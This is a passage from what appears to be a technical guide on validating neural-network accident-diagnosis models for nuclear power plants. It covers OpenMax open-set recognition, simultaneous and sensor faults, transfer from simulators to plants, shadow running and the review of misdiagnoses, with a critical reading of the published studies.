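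The written plan should also name the model version, the range the test runs come from, and what counts as a correct answer when two procedures are both reasonable. Someone other than the developer should generate the runs and keep them until the test. If the model fails, the criteria stay the same and the revised model needs new test runs, because the developer will have learned from the old ones.

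## Testing beyond the training data

A model can pass every test in the previous section and still fail in a plant, because those tests use events the model was trained on, healthy sensors and simulated signals. Validators therefore also have to test it on events it never learned, with faulty sensors, and on data from the plant itself. Developers can simulate as many unknown events and sensor faults as they need, but plant data are much harder to get, and there are almost none for accidents.

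### Why a classifier has to name a known event

As described in the first section, softmax always gives an unlisted fault a listed label, sometimes with a probability near 1. The probability can be this high because the network learns only the boundaries between known events, and a new fault may fall far from all of them, deep inside one event's region.

Open-set recognition methods let a classifier indicate that an event matches none of those it was trained on. *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (2023), which discusses signals in nuclear plants, distinguishes open-set recognition from ordinary anomaly detection, which can flag unusual signals but cannot tell one known fault from another. A diagnosis model has to flag unusual signals and also tell known faults apart.

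A model that can refuse to answer can make two new kinds of error. It can give an unknown fault a known label (a missed unknown) or call a known condition unknown (a needless refusal). *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) notes that missed unknowns can lead to wrong decisions, while needless refusals add to operators' work. A single accuracy figure combines the two errors, so validators should ask for the rate of each.

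### OpenMax step by step

OpenMax adds an "unknown" class to a trained network without changing its weights. Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, tested it on accident diagnosis at KAERI. It uses the scores that the network computes before the softmax step. The preparation uses only training data:

1. Keep the training examples that the network classifies correctly.
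2. For each event, average their scores to get a typical set of scores.
3. Measure how far each example lies from its event's typical scores. Kim, Chae and Koo multiply the straight-line distance by one minus the cosine similarity, so scores in the same proportions count as close whatever their size.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances for each event. A setting called η (eta) fixes how many distances count as extreme.

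For each new input, the program then measures the distance from every event's typical scores. The fitted curve turns each distance into a number ωₙ between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means that the input looks like event *n*, and a value near 1 means that it lies further out than almost any training example of that event. OpenMax uses these numbers to move part of each event's score *z*ₙ to the unknown class, which has the index 0:

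*z*′ₙ = (1 − ωₙ) × *z*ₙ

*z*′₀ = Σₙ ωₙ*z*ₙ

Softmax then turns the revised scores, including the one for "unknown", into probabilities. Here are three invented inputs to a model whose classes are loss of coolant, tube rupture and steam line break, in that order. Ordinary softmax gives loss of coolant a probability of 0.976 in all three cases.

| Input | Scores | ω | Revised scores | Score for "unknown" | Loss of coolant | Unknown |
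|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real loss of coolant | 6, 2, 1 | 0.05, 1, 1 | 5.7, 0, 0 | 3.3 | 91% | 8% |
| An unlisted fault | 5, 1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 5.5 | 0.7% | 98.5% |
| A stranger unlisted fault | 1, −3, −4 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | −6 | 33% | 0.1% |

OpenMax handles the first two inputs well. It fails on the third, the unlisted fault from the first section, because the negative scores add up to a negative score for "unknown", which ranks it last. If every score from the network were ten points higher, ordinary softmax would give the same answers, but OpenMax, with ω still at 1, would give "unknown" nearly 100%. A validator should find out whether the network's scores can be negative and how the developer's program treats them. A second rule that refuses any diagnosis below, say, 50% would catch the third input.

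### The evidence from nine networks

Kim, Chae and Koo simulated three accidents in a 900-megawatt Westinghouse reactor: loss of coolant, tube rupture and steam line break. They trained each network on two of the accidents and used the other as the unknown. They also varied the activation function, the formula that each unit in the network applies to its weighted inputs. With three choices of unknown accident and three activation functions (ELU, ReLU and tanh), this made nine networks. All nine scored 100% on the accidents they had learned. With OpenMax added, they detected the unknown accident in these shares of cases:

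| Accident left out of training | ELU | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam line break | 99.06% | 37.77% | 89.38% |
| Tube rupture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Loss of coolant | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on known accidents fell only slightly, by at most 1.43 percentage points for any one accident. The first row is the most useful to a validator. Its three networks differed only in activation function and all scored perfectly on known accidents, yet one of them missed 62% of the steam line breaks, a failure that an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed. Kim, Chae and Koo leave explaining this difference to later work. They give one result for each combination, so luck in training could also account for some of it.

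The high accuracy figures are weak evidence because Kim, Chae and Koo tried many values of η and reported the one with the best mean accuracy, which included accuracy on the "unknown" accident. A plant could not choose η this way because it would have no data on unexpected faults. They acknowledge the problem and suggest choosing η by treating a known event as unknown. The chosen value would then need testing on a different event, but three accidents are too few for that, because leaving out one for tuning and another for testing gives the network only one to learn.

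The number of independent cases is also small. The 2,511 windows appear to come from 81 runs, with 31 windows each. Each window lasts five minutes and starts ten seconds after the one before, so neighbouring windows share about 97% of their data. The windows were divided 70:15:15, apparently without keeping each run in a single set, so the perfect scores on known accidents probably benefit from leakage. Leakage does not affect the results on unknown accidents, because the network never saw any of their runs. But there were only 15 tube ruptures, and a perfect result on 15 independent runs is consistent with a true miss rate of 18%.

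The task was also fairly easy because the three accidents differ greatly and the earliest window ends ten minutes after the reactor trip, when their symptoms have had time to diverge. An unlisted abnormal event that shares its alarms with a listed one would be harder to detect in 60 seconds.

For a better test in the running example, the developer could train a copy of the model on 15 of the 19 procedures, choose η on two others, and test on the remaining two. Ten such rounds would use every procedure as an unknown at least once. These rounds test only copies, so the finished model also needs a test on faults from the 63 unlisted procedures, such as a lost power supply or a dropped control rod. The second stage needs its own way to reject unknown causes, because the first stage may choose the right procedure for a cause that was not in the second stage's training data.

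### Other ways to refuse, and what refusing costs

The simplest alternative to OpenMax is to reject any diagnosis whose softmax probability is below a threshold, but this lets confident mistakes through. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, has the same weakness because it is low whenever one class has most of the probability. *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* describes a detector that combines entropy with extreme value theory, which also underlies the Weibull step in OpenMax.

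An ensemble combines several trained networks and gives no diagnosis when their outputs differ. This catches inputs near the boundaries between events, but networks trained on the same runs may all make the same mistake on a new fault. A one-class support vector machine ignores the event labels and draws a single boundary around all the training data. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, can also detect unfamiliar data because it usually rebuilds such data badly.

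Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *基于 L-D 对抗神经网络框架的热工系统开放集事故诊断研究*, trained two networks against each other to separate unknown faults from known ones. They tested the method on simulated accidents and measurements from a test rig, and report 5–15% better accuracy on unknown faults than OpenMax and a one-class support vector machine. The measurements make this stronger evidence than simulation alone. However, the comparison covers only unknown faults, and a detector can catch more of those by labelling more faults as unknown. The method also learns the features of unknown faults step by step, so a validator would have to check that this learning did not use any faults from the final test.

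Every method has some setting that trades missed unknowns for needless refusals. In OpenMax it is η. Kim, Chae and Koo found that higher values generally detect more unknown accidents but can make the network worse at known ones. In this invented example, a model faces 1,000 events, 700 on its list and 300 not:

| Setting | Missed unknowns | Needless refusals | Unlisted events with a wrong name | Listed events refused |
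|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 1% | 120 | 7 |
| Middle | 10% | 5% | 30 | 35 |
| Strict | 2% | 20% | 6 | 140 |

The middle setting makes the fewest errors, but some errors are more serious than others. In the earlier illustration, the crew had 12 minutes. After a refusal, they would spend one minute waiting for the model, six searching and four acting, and finish in 11. After a wrong diagnosis, they needed 13. These times favour the strict setting, because a refusal only wastes the model's help, while a missed unknown event makes the crew too late. However, operators may lose interest in a model that refuses a fifth of the events it was trained on, so the choice also depends on how crews respond to refusals.

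The share of unlisted events matters just as much. The plant's event records would show how often events outside the running example's list occur.

### Two faults at once

A model that outputs only one class cannot describe two simultaneous faults, and training on every combination of faults is impractical because there are so many. The 224 sub-procedures for the APR-1400 would give 24,976 pairs, even without varying the size or timing of the faults.

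In *Approach to diagnosing multiple abnormal events with single-event training data*, Shin, Cho and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy a model loses on pairs of events that were not in its training data. Using the same type of simulator as the running example, they trained a network on 15 abnormal events, each simulated on its own. The network gave a separate yes or no for each event, so it could in principle report two. It was 100% accurate on single events. They then simulated all 105 pairs at 49 combinations of severity, 5,145 runs in total, and its accuracy fell to about 61%. For pairs that included a loss of seal water to a primary pump, it identified both events only 25% of the time.

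The team then replaced the single network with 15 small ones, each for detecting one event, and accuracy on pairs rose to about 79%. Restricting each network to the 100 signals most useful for recognising its event raised accuracy to 94.21%. The restriction helps because a second fault elsewhere in the plant disturbs fewer of the signals that each network uses. Accuracy was similar, at 94.97%, when the second fault started 30 seconds after the first.

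These figures are probably a little high, because Shin, Cho and colleagues chose the number of signals, 100, that did best on the test pairs. Every alternative they tried also scored above 91%, however. The perfect result on single events is less informative, because the training and test runs apparently used the same 49 severities. The method could also struggle with closely linked systems. For example, the charging line brings water into the primary loop and the letdown line takes it out, so faults in the two can produce similar changes. The team say they cannot rule out such coupled effects and that some pairs may need their own training data.

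The model in the running example can output only one procedure, so the validator has to decide before testing what counts as a correct answer when two faults occur together. Identifying either fault would at least start the crew on a relevant procedure, and giving no diagnosis would also be acceptable. The important failure is diagnosing an event that is not present. This test is needed even if the model's stated use is limited to single faults, because operators may not know that there are two.

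### Faulty sensors

A nuclear plant has over 10,000 sensors and detectors, according to *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations*, so a diagnosis model will probably have to work with a few faulty ones. A validator can imitate the main kinds of fault by altering recorded runs:

| Sensor fault | How to imitate it | Why it can mislead the model |
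|---|---|---|
| Drift | Add an error that grows over hours or weeks | Within one minute of data it looks like a steady offset |
| Stuck value | Hold the reading at its level from before the event | The reading looks healthy while the plant changes |
| Noise | Add random variation, within and beyond the instrument's accuracy | It can hide small early symptoms |
| Missing signal | Insert whatever the plant computer would, such as zero or the last reading | A pressure of zero looks like a catastrophic leak |

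As with removing signals to look for shortcuts, the validator has to make these alterations before any scaling or compression.

Altering recorded runs to imitate a sensor fault takes little effort, but it gives wrong results when the sensor feeds a control system. If a pressurizer pressure sensor reads too low, the control system switches on the heaters and the real pressure rises. The recording doesn't include this response, so the developer has to inject this kind of fault into the simulator. The tests should also include sensors that fail together because they share a power supply, and healthy plants with a faulty sensor, where the model should not report an event.

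Random noise alone is too easy a test, because random errors partly cancel over many readings, whereas a drifting or stuck sensor is wrong in the same direction every time. Lee (2020), in *Development of the Machine Learning-based Safety Significant Factor Inference Model*, trained a recurrent network to estimate fuel temperature in a small experimental reactor, and its estimates stayed within 1% even with 5% random noise in the measurements.

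Kang and Seong (2017), in *Suggestion of a RNN-based Plant Diagnosis System for Extreme Situations*, tested how stuck sensors affect the diagnosis of a pressurizer relief valve that has stuck open, the fault that occurred at Three Mile Island. Their network took in 100 signals and gave the correct event a probability of 99.58%. When they froze the temperature reading of the tank that collects the escaping steam, the probability did not change. They found this hard to believe, so they froze the pressurizer pressure reading as well, and the probability fell to 88.03%. A system of hand-written rules had dropped from 100% to 72.71% with only the first sensor frozen.

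The comparison favours the network because the rules used only a handful of symptoms. The percentages are also the network's own probabilities for one scenario, so they do not show how often it would be right. An unchanged probability may only mean that the network had never used the frozen sensor. Relevance scores can help a validator choose sensors whose failure would matter.

### Checking and repairing signals before diagnosis

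Many designs put a separate program in front of the diagnosis model to find bad signals and replace them with estimates. The program relies on the links between signals. If three of four related temperatures rise and the fourth stays flat, it can flag the fourth and estimate it from the others.

In *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2022) tested whether an autoencoder improves diagnosis from damaged data, using 356 simulated loss-of-coolant accidents in the Chinese HPR1000 reactor. They added noise, blanked out up to 40% of the data in 20-second blocks, and trained the autoencoder to recover the original signals. Simple classifiers then used its compressed version of the data to decide whether the break was in a hot or a cold pipe. Their F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false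 positives, were between 0.86 and 0.93. Networks that worked directly on the damaged data scored 0.60 to 0.66, not much better than guessing between the two locations.

The test data were the same 356 breaks used in training, with fresh noise and new gaps. The result shows that the method can handle new noise and gaps in accidents it was trained on, but not how it would handle a new break. In that case, the autoencoder might reconstruct a plausible signal from the wrong accident.

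Repair can also hide a new fault, as the first section explained. KAERI's design, which Chae and colleagues describe, uses a variational autoencoder, a type that learns the range of normal variation as well as typical values, to decide whether signals resemble its training data. A validator should test this kind of program on four sets of runs:

- known events with healthy sensors, which should pass unchanged
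- known events with faulty sensors, which the program should repair
- unlisted events with healthy sensors, which should lead to a refusal and no repair
- unlisted events with faulty sensors, which should also lead to a refusal

The third set is the most important, because needlessly correcting sensor readings there can make the model confidently misdiagnose an event it could have flagged as unknown. The whole chain needs testing as well as its parts. Choi and Lee (2023), in *RNN-based integrated system for real-time sensor fault detection*, connected a network that detects sensor faults to one that diagnoses accidents without the faulty sensors. In such a system, the fault detector's mistakes and delays carry over to the diagnosis model, and a test on perfectly cleaned data would miss them.

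### Why plant signals differ from simulated ones

Even a good simulator is a simplified model that matches the plant's design more closely than the real plant does. Real pumps wear, valves leak slightly, instruments read slightly off the true values, and engineers modify equipment after the simulator's last update. A network may also have learned to use simulator artefacts as shortcuts.

Even simulators of two similar plants differ visibly. Cho and Lee (2023), in *The Compatible Abnormality Diagnosis Model in the distinct Nuclear Power Plants*, compared the 3KEYMASTER simulator with one for the Barakah plant. Both simulate two-loop, 1,400-megawatt designs. In the same kind of event, the level in one tank started at a different value in each simulator and rose by a different amount. The condenser's cooling water temperature also took a different time to recover.

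Cho and Lee then tested how much such differences matter. They trained a network on ten abnormal events and the normal state, and tested it on runs with small random offsets, changes in how fast signals moved, and noise. They also changed how quickly each fault reached full size. The network was right 9.39% of the time, and 9.09% when they doubled the disturbances. Giving the same answer every time would also score 9.09%, because there were 11 classes.

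The remedy was to feed the network the change in each signal from before to after the fault, instead of the signal's level. Accuracy rose to 94.67%. Also converting each change into graded categories, such as a decrease or an increase, raised accuracy to 99.03%, or 94.61% with the doubled disturbances. However, the method took its two readings at fixed times before and after a fault whose start was known. In a plant, the "before" reading could be taken an hour into a slow leak. The test should therefore vary the time of the baseline reading.

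### Training for a plant the model has not seen

Tests on a second simulator are the best available substitute for a test on the plant. Lee and Kim (2022), in *Concept of Robust AI with Meta-Learning for Accident Diagnosis*, trained an ordinary network on a simulator of a 900-megawatt Westinghouse reactor. It was right 99.78% of the time on its training data, but on a simulator of the APR-1400 it failed in most cases except losses of coolant. Its success on those may not show much skill, because a network that calls nearly everything a loss of coolant would also get them right.

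Lee and Kim compared it with a form of meta-learning, which trains a network to extract features that carry over to new situations. They plotted the last two minutes of 15 signals as small graphs, each showing how far the signal had moved from its steady value. The network turned each set of graphs into a short list of numbers and learned to produce similar lists for examples of the same accident. It diagnosed a new case by choosing the accident whose average list was closest. The network correctly diagnosed the normal state, all ten losses of coolant and all ten tube ruptures on the second simulator. It also recognised steam line breaks outside the containment building but failed on those inside. It may have failed because a steam line break inside raises the building's pressure and temperature, as a loss of coolant does.

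A later study, *Event diagnosis method for a nuclear power plant using meta-learning* (2024), reports 117 correct diagnoses out of 117 on APR-1400 simulators after training on a Westinghouse simulator. If the scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be 2.5%. This is good evidence that a model can transfer between simulators, but weaker evidence that it would work in a real plant, because simulators may share simplifications that no plant has. A method that picks the event with the nearest average also returns a diagnosis even when no known event is close, so it needs a maximum distance beyond which it gives no diagnosis.

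Knowledge distillation is less well tested. In this method, a large "teacher" network assigns probabilities to the possible accidents in each training example, for instance 90% tube rupture, 7% loss of coolant and 3% steam line break. A smaller "student" network learns from these probabilities as well as from the correct label, so it also learns which accidents resemble each other. This may prevent overfitting. *Robust Nuclear Power Plant AI Modeling* (Chae, Kim and Koo, 2023) proposes training the teacher on one simulator and comparing both networks on two others, one of a similar plant and one of a different design, but reports no results. Because the teacher would be trained on only one simulator, its probabilities would contain no information about how another plant behaves.

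Domain adaptation uses plant data during training and penalises the network when its internal features for simulated and real data have different distributions. Nearly all plant data come from normal operation, so if the developer matches them to a simulated set full of faults, the network may learn to make faults look normal. It is safer to match normal plant data with normal simulated data and then check that the model can still recognise the faults.

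### Replaying recorded plant events

A replay feeds the recorded signals of a past event into the model as if they were live. It is the most direct test of diagnosis on real data. In *Robust Abnormality Diagnosis Model Considering Nuclear Power Plants Data Trends*, Cho and Lee say they aim to train the change-based method on a simulator and test it on data from a real plant.

The first obstacle to replaying a plant's recordings is often that they lack some of the input the model needs. The model in the running example needs 2,829 signals every second, while a plant may record fewer signals, at longer intervals, or only when a value changes. If the developer fills the gaps with estimates, the replay tests those estimates too. The true event should be taken from the plant's investigation, and the validator should hide it from the developer until the model has produced its diagnosis. Recordings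 also contain the crew's actions, so the validator should mark when the operators first intervened and assess the diagnoses made before that point separately.

Simulating each replayed event with the same starting state and fault size is also worthwhile. If the model diagnoses the simulated event correctly but gets the recording wrong, the cause is probably a difference between the simulator and the plant. If it gets both wrong, the model has a problem with the event itself.

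Few plants will have many suitable recordings. If a model diagnosed ten out of ten replays correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would still be 26%, and that bound would apply only to the kinds of event that had occurred. Replays are therefore more useful for finding problems than for showing that the error rate is low.

### Shadow running

Shadow running means operating the model on live plant data without showing its output to operators, so a bad diagnosis cannot mislead them. The developer freezes the model's weights and settings beforehand, and the system records every diagnosis and every refusal to give one. When an alarm sounds, reviewers compare the model's answer with the event that the plant's staff eventually identify.

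Running the model on live plant data is a good way to measure false alarms, because a healthy plant supplies test data continuously. If the model gives no false diagnosis in 18 months, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is about one every six months. Eighteen months would also cover every season and, at many plants, a full cycle between refuellings. The trial would reveal practical faults that simulations typically leave out, such as a frozen data link or a renamed signal.

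Shadow running also tests the refusal method. If OpenMax or an autoencoder classifies much of the plant's normal operation as unknown, the simulated data do not match the plant closely enough. Relaxing the threshold to stop these refusals would also make the method miss more unknown faults, so the developer would need to repeat the tests on unlisted events afterwards.

The trial is a slow way to measure how well the model diagnoses faults. If a fault occurs on average once every ten years, the chance of seeing it in 18 months is about 14%. Most of the 34 sub-procedures in the running example would probably not be needed during the trial. Plants of the same design could pool their results if they run the same version of the model and their signals match.

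### What the lack of accident data leaves untested

*Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning* describes data from operating plants as very difficult to collect and accident data as even harder. Kang and Seong count three severe accidents in nuclear power's history. Only the one at Three Mile Island happened in a pressurized water reactor, and its 1979 recordings do not match the inputs of a model built for the APR-1400. Less severe accidents, such as tube ruptures, have been more common, but instruments and control systems differ between plant designs, which limits the use of recordings from one design for another.

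Test rigs can provide some of the missing test data. They use real water, steam and sensors, and an operator can break a pipe on purpose. But a rig is usually much smaller than a plant and has fewer systems, so a model needs retraining before it can use the rig's data. The test is therefore better evidence for the method than for the finished model.

No one can check a plant's diagnosis model against most real accidents before they happen. The largest uncertainty is how the model will perform when several problems occur together. Kang and Seong point out that an extreme accident can also damage instruments, so the model may have to diagnose an unfamiliar event with several failed sensors and signals unlike the simulator's. Most of the studies above test one of these problems at a time. Developers can at least include all three in the same simulated runs and measure how often the model refuses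 to give a diagnosis.

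## Analysing misdiagnoses

An accuracy test gives the validator a list of runs that the model misdiagnosed. The list is often short enough to review one run at a time. In the running example, it has 33 runs for the GRU version and 16 for the LSTM. The validator has to find out why each diagnosis was wrong, because different causes need different remedies. For instance, more training runs will help if the developer simulated too few small leaks, but not if two faults produce the same readings for the first minute.

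### Reviewing one error

A reviewer can take each error through the same six steps:

1. Save everything the model used: the raw signals from a few minutes before the fault to the end of the run, the alarms, the weights, and the settings for scaling and compression.
2. Run the saved signals through the same version of the model. If the wrong diagnosis does not come back, the cause is probably in the data link or the surrounding software.
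3. Plot the probabilities from both stages second by second, with the alarms on the same time axis. The plot shows whether the model was wrong from the start, changed its answer later or kept switching.
4. Find the cause, using the experiments described below.
5. Rate the consequence. The penalties from the accuracy test are a starting point, but the reviewer should also work out what the crew would have done in this particular run and how much time they would have had left.
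6. Search for similar cases, among correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones.

The last step, checking the correct diagnoses, is easy to skip because they don't look like a problem. Suppose a model gets one of 60 tube leaks wrong. If the right procedure led by at least 90 percentage points in the other 59, the error may be isolated. If it led by less than 10 points in 12 of them, a little sensor noise could turn those into errors too, so the model has trouble with 13 runs instead of one. The reviewer should also look for runs that ended correctly after a long spell on the wrong procedure, and for the reverse confusion, such as charging faults diagnosed as tube leaks.

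### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Typical evidence | Experiment to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Two events look alike early on | The probability is split between them, and the right event pulls ahead later | Train a small classifier on these two events alone and see whether it can separate them |
| Missing training cases | The run is far from every training run of the true event | Simulate more runs like it, train a copy of the model on some and test it on the rest |
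| Wrong label | The model is steady and confident, and its answer is defensible | Ask an engineer to diagnose the run without seeing the label |
| Sensor fault | One reading conflicts with related readings | Replace that reading with an estimate and repeat the diagnosis |
| Shortcut | A signal with no physical link to the event has a high relevance score | Give that signal its healthy value and repeat the diagnosis |
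| Error passed from one stage to the next | The first stage had already chosen the wrong procedure | Run the second-stage network for the right procedure |

It makes sense to check labels and sensors first because those checks are quick. The reviewer can usually rule out sensor faults on ordinary simulator runs, since nobody injected any.

Early similarity and missing training cases are harder to tell apart because both can make the model uncertain. In their comparison of uncertainty methods for rotating machinery faults, Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024) separate uncertainty about unseen faults from uncertainty caused by noise. A reviewer can make a similar distinction by training several copies of the model. If every copy splits its probability between the same two events, the signals are probably ambiguous. If the copies give confident but different diagnoses, the training data probably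 include too few runs of that kind. Wang, Lin and Dinh found that, with a suitable method and threshold, uncertainty estimates could identify unseen data for neural networks that simulate a reactor.

Two causes can also act together. In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which concerns a space launcher, confidence was low at least partly because the data contained few healthy cases and because these overlapped with the faults.

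Some errors are due to chance in training. The LSTM made only 16 errors on the same test runs, so it must have correctly diagnosed at least 17 of the 33 runs that the GRU got wrong. Ambiguous signals are unlikely to fully explain the GRU's errors on those 17. The runs that both versions got wrong would be the best place to look for problems in the data.

For a model that classifies faults in several levels, accuracy at each level shows where the errors begin. *Research on fault diagnosis of nuclear power first-second circuit* (2024) reports these accuracies for a three-level classifier. On primary-loop faults, its network was right 97.22% of the time at the top level and 96.23% at the bottom. If a mistake at the top always carries down, about three-quarters of the network's errors began there. The accuracy of an older method in the same comparison fell from 95.35% to 80.41%, so under the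 same assumption about three-quarters of its errors began below the top level.

In the running example, the second-stage networks scored 100% during cross-validation, so nearly all the errors probably start in the first stage. In *Abnormality diagnosis model for nuclear power plants using two-stage gated recurrent units*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) concluded from an earlier version with ten procedures that the first stage was the key to accuracy. They also expected the two stages to make mistakes easier to spot.

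### Three errors from the running example

Kim and colleagues show three misdiagnosed runs in detail. They plot the second stage's probabilities but do not investigate why the first stage chose the wrong procedure, so the causes suggested here are inferences from how the plant works. In all three cases, the wrong procedure also had more training runs than the correct one, which may have contributed to the error.

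In one run, the model diagnosed a steam generator tube leak as a charging water fault. These events could easily look alike at first. A tube leak drains water from the primary loop, so the charging system has to supply more, and the level falls in the volume control tank that feeds it. A leak in the charging line can also lower that level. Radiation in the secondary loop would distinguish the two, but after a small leak the monitors may not show a clear rise within 60 seconds. Small leaks are generally slow to show. According to the 2020 paper, the first alarm for a small leak in the charging system takes several minutes.

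Alternatively, the compression step may have discarded the radiation readings, because few of the 19 procedures would affect them. The reviewer can test this by rebuilding those readings from the 20 components. If the original readings rise and the rebuilt ones stay flat, compression removed the evidence. Either way, the crew would look for a charging fault until a radiation alarm contradicted the advice, while slightly radioactive water kept entering the secondary loop.

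In another run, the model diagnosed a leaking pressurizer relief valve as a fault in the reactor makeup water system. One sub-procedure for that system covers a low level in the volume control tank. A leaking relief valve can also lower that level, because the charging system draws water from the tank to replace what is lost. The model may therefore have identified a symptom instead of the cause. Li and Groth point out that a model can detect an abnormal condition and still fail to separate root causes from symptoms.

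However, the second stage's behaviour doesn't fit this explanation very well. A falling tank level should have favoured the low-level sub-procedure, but no sub-procedure stood out. If the explanation is still right, this is probably the most serious of the three errors, because the low tank level would match an entry condition of the wrong procedure and the crew might refill the tank while the valve kept leaking.

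The remaining error is the hardest to explain. The model diagnosed a makeup water fault as a fault in the circulating water system, which cools the condenser. These systems are in different parts of the plant and have no obvious symptoms in common, so the error seems more likely to come from a learned shortcut or chance variation in training than from the two faults looking alike early on. To test for a shortcut, a reviewer could set the circulating water signals to their normal values and repeat the diagnosis. To test for chance, they could retrain the network a few times and see whether the error returns.

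### How the consistency check works

The second stage was unstable in all three runs, and Kim and colleagues use this instability to detect errors. When the first stage is right, the probability of one sub-procedure usually stays close to 1. When it is wrong, the probabilities often fluctuate or stay low, although the probability of a wrong sub-procedure can also be steady.

The team noticed three patterns in misdiagnosed runs: several sub-procedures took turns in the lead, one started high and dropped quickly, or none stood out. They designed three filters to catch them:

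- The average filter looks for a mean probability below 0.5 after the first 30 seconds.
- The drop filter looks for a fall of more than 0.1 between the middle and the end of the minute.
- The minimum filter looks for a probability of 0.1 or less at any time.

Anyone reproducing the check would need to know which probability the filters follow. Softmax always gives the most probable sub-procedure at least 0.5 when there are two sub-procedures and at least 0.33 when there are three. A minimum of 0.1 therefore makes sense only if the filter follows one fixed sub-procedure throughout, or if the network has additional outputs.

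The paper also does not explain how the filters combine, but the tuning results imply that, in at least some cases, two or more filters had to respond before the check flagged a run. With the average threshold at 0.7, the check flagged 47 correct LSTM diagnoses when the drop filter compared the end of the minute with the 10-second mark, and 20 when it used the 30-second mark. If any one filter had been enough to flag a run, this change could have removed at most three flags, because all the filters together had flagged only three correct diagnoses when the average threshold was 0.5.

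When the check flags a run, the program excludes the procedure that the first stage chose, takes the second most probable one and runs the second-stage network for it. It then repeats the check on the new result. Kim and colleagues report these results for their 1,978 test runs:

| | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnoses | 33 | 16 |
| Misdiagnoses flagged | 7 | 13 |
| Flagged misdiagnoses corrected by the second choice | 6 | 13 |
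| Misdiagnoses that still looked consistent | 26 | 3 |
| Correct diagnoses flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy before and after | 98.33%, 98.64% | 99.19%, 99.85% |

In 19 of the 20 flagged errors, the first stage had ranked the correct procedure second. It would be useful to know where the correct procedure ranked in the 29 errors that the check missed.

The check worked well for the LSTM. The error rate among diagnoses that passed it was 0.15%, down from 0.81%. The GRU's rate fell only from 1.67% to 1.32%, so a "consistent" label on the display would add little assurance. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals for the share of errors caught are wide, at about 9–39% for the GRU and 54–96% for the LSTM. The results also come from one trained copy of each network, and Kim and colleagues do not explain why the two differ so much.

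The check cannot flag a fault that the first stage labels as normal, because the normal state has no sub-procedures. The check also needs the full 60 seconds of data, and operators may already have acted on an earlier answer by then.

Pooling procedures causes another problem, because tube leaks, relief valve leaks and faults in the feedwater pumps' recirculation valves share one second-stage network. If the first stage mistakes a tube leak for a relief valve leak, this network may still steadily diagnose a tube leak, since it was trained on them, and the filters would not detect the error. A simple remedy is for the program to also flag any sub-procedure that does not belong to the procedure chosen in the first stage.

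### Which data set the thresholds

Kim and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the one that worked best for both networks. If they tuned the thresholds on the same runs that they used for the final results, those results are probably too good. Their paper does not identify the tuning runs, and its counts of flagged errors do not agree:

| Part of the paper | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
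| Errors sorted into the three patterns | 10 | 8 |
| Errors flagged during tuning, with any thresholds | 9 | 8 |
| Errors flagged in the final results | 7 | 13 |

The counts differ between tuning and the final test, so the networks, runs or thresholds must have changed. If the team tuned on separate runs, the final test of the thresholds may be fair. But they also say they found the unstable patterns by applying the model to the test data, which would mean that the test runs influenced the design of the filters.

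An earlier conference paper, *Validation and Re-diagnosis Using Consistency Check Algorithm* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2021), reports the same 33 and 16 errors, with the same 7 and 13 flagged and 6 and 13 corrected, but out of 9,890 runs instead of 1,978. The larger figure is the total number of abnormal runs, including those used for training in the later paper. If 9,890 is right, the error rates are 0.33% and 0.16%, and many of the diagnoses were probably of runs that the model had been trained on. The 98.3% and 99.2% accuracies would then not be held-out results. If 1,978 is right, the earlier paper merely gave the wrong total.

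A list of the misdiagnosed runs should show whether any came from the training data. The later test set contains every fifth run of each sub-procedure, so a misdiagnosed run numbered 7 or 23, for example, must be a training run.

The tuning results also show that looser thresholds would not have helped catch the GRU's errors. With the other settings unchanged, raising the average threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 caught no additional errors, but it increased the number of correct diagnoses flagged from 0 to 23 for the GRU and from 1 to 20 for the LSTM. The missed errors must have looked at least as steady as many correct diagnoses. False flags are harmful in this design because they make the program discard the right procedure.

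### A second network that predicts errors

A separate network trained to predict a model's errors can also flag them. This works for single-stage models and for faults labelled as normal. Keehoon Kim and Eric Bartlett developed the approach at Iowa State University in the 1990s, long before the UNIST model.

*Nuclear Power Plant Fault-Diagnosis Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Kim, Aljundi and Bartlett, 1992) describes the first version. The diagnosis network read 33 plant variables at a single moment and distinguished ten events simulated for the San Onofre plant in California. To find out where it was likely to be wrong, the team removed one of its 113 training examples, trained the network on the others and had it diagnose the removed one. They recorded the size of the error and the difference between that example and its nearest neighbour in the remaining data. After repeating this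 for every example, they trained the second network to predict the error from the plant variables and the difference. They accepted a diagnosis only when the predicted error was below 0.1.

The network diagnosed a steam line break after 4 seconds, but the predicted error took another 31 seconds to fall below the limit. It diagnosed a turbine trip from 50% power after one second, but the predicted error never fell below the limit. The team attribute this to the training data, since the other nine events started at 100% power. A persistently high predicted error can therefore reveal missing training cases. *Reliability assessment of nuclear power plant fault-diagnostic systems using artificial neural networks* (Kim, 1994) also describes this use. But all ten diagnoses were eventually correct, and both networks had learned from the same ten simulations. The experiment therefore provides little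 evidence of how often the method would catch a lasting misdiagnosis in a new run.

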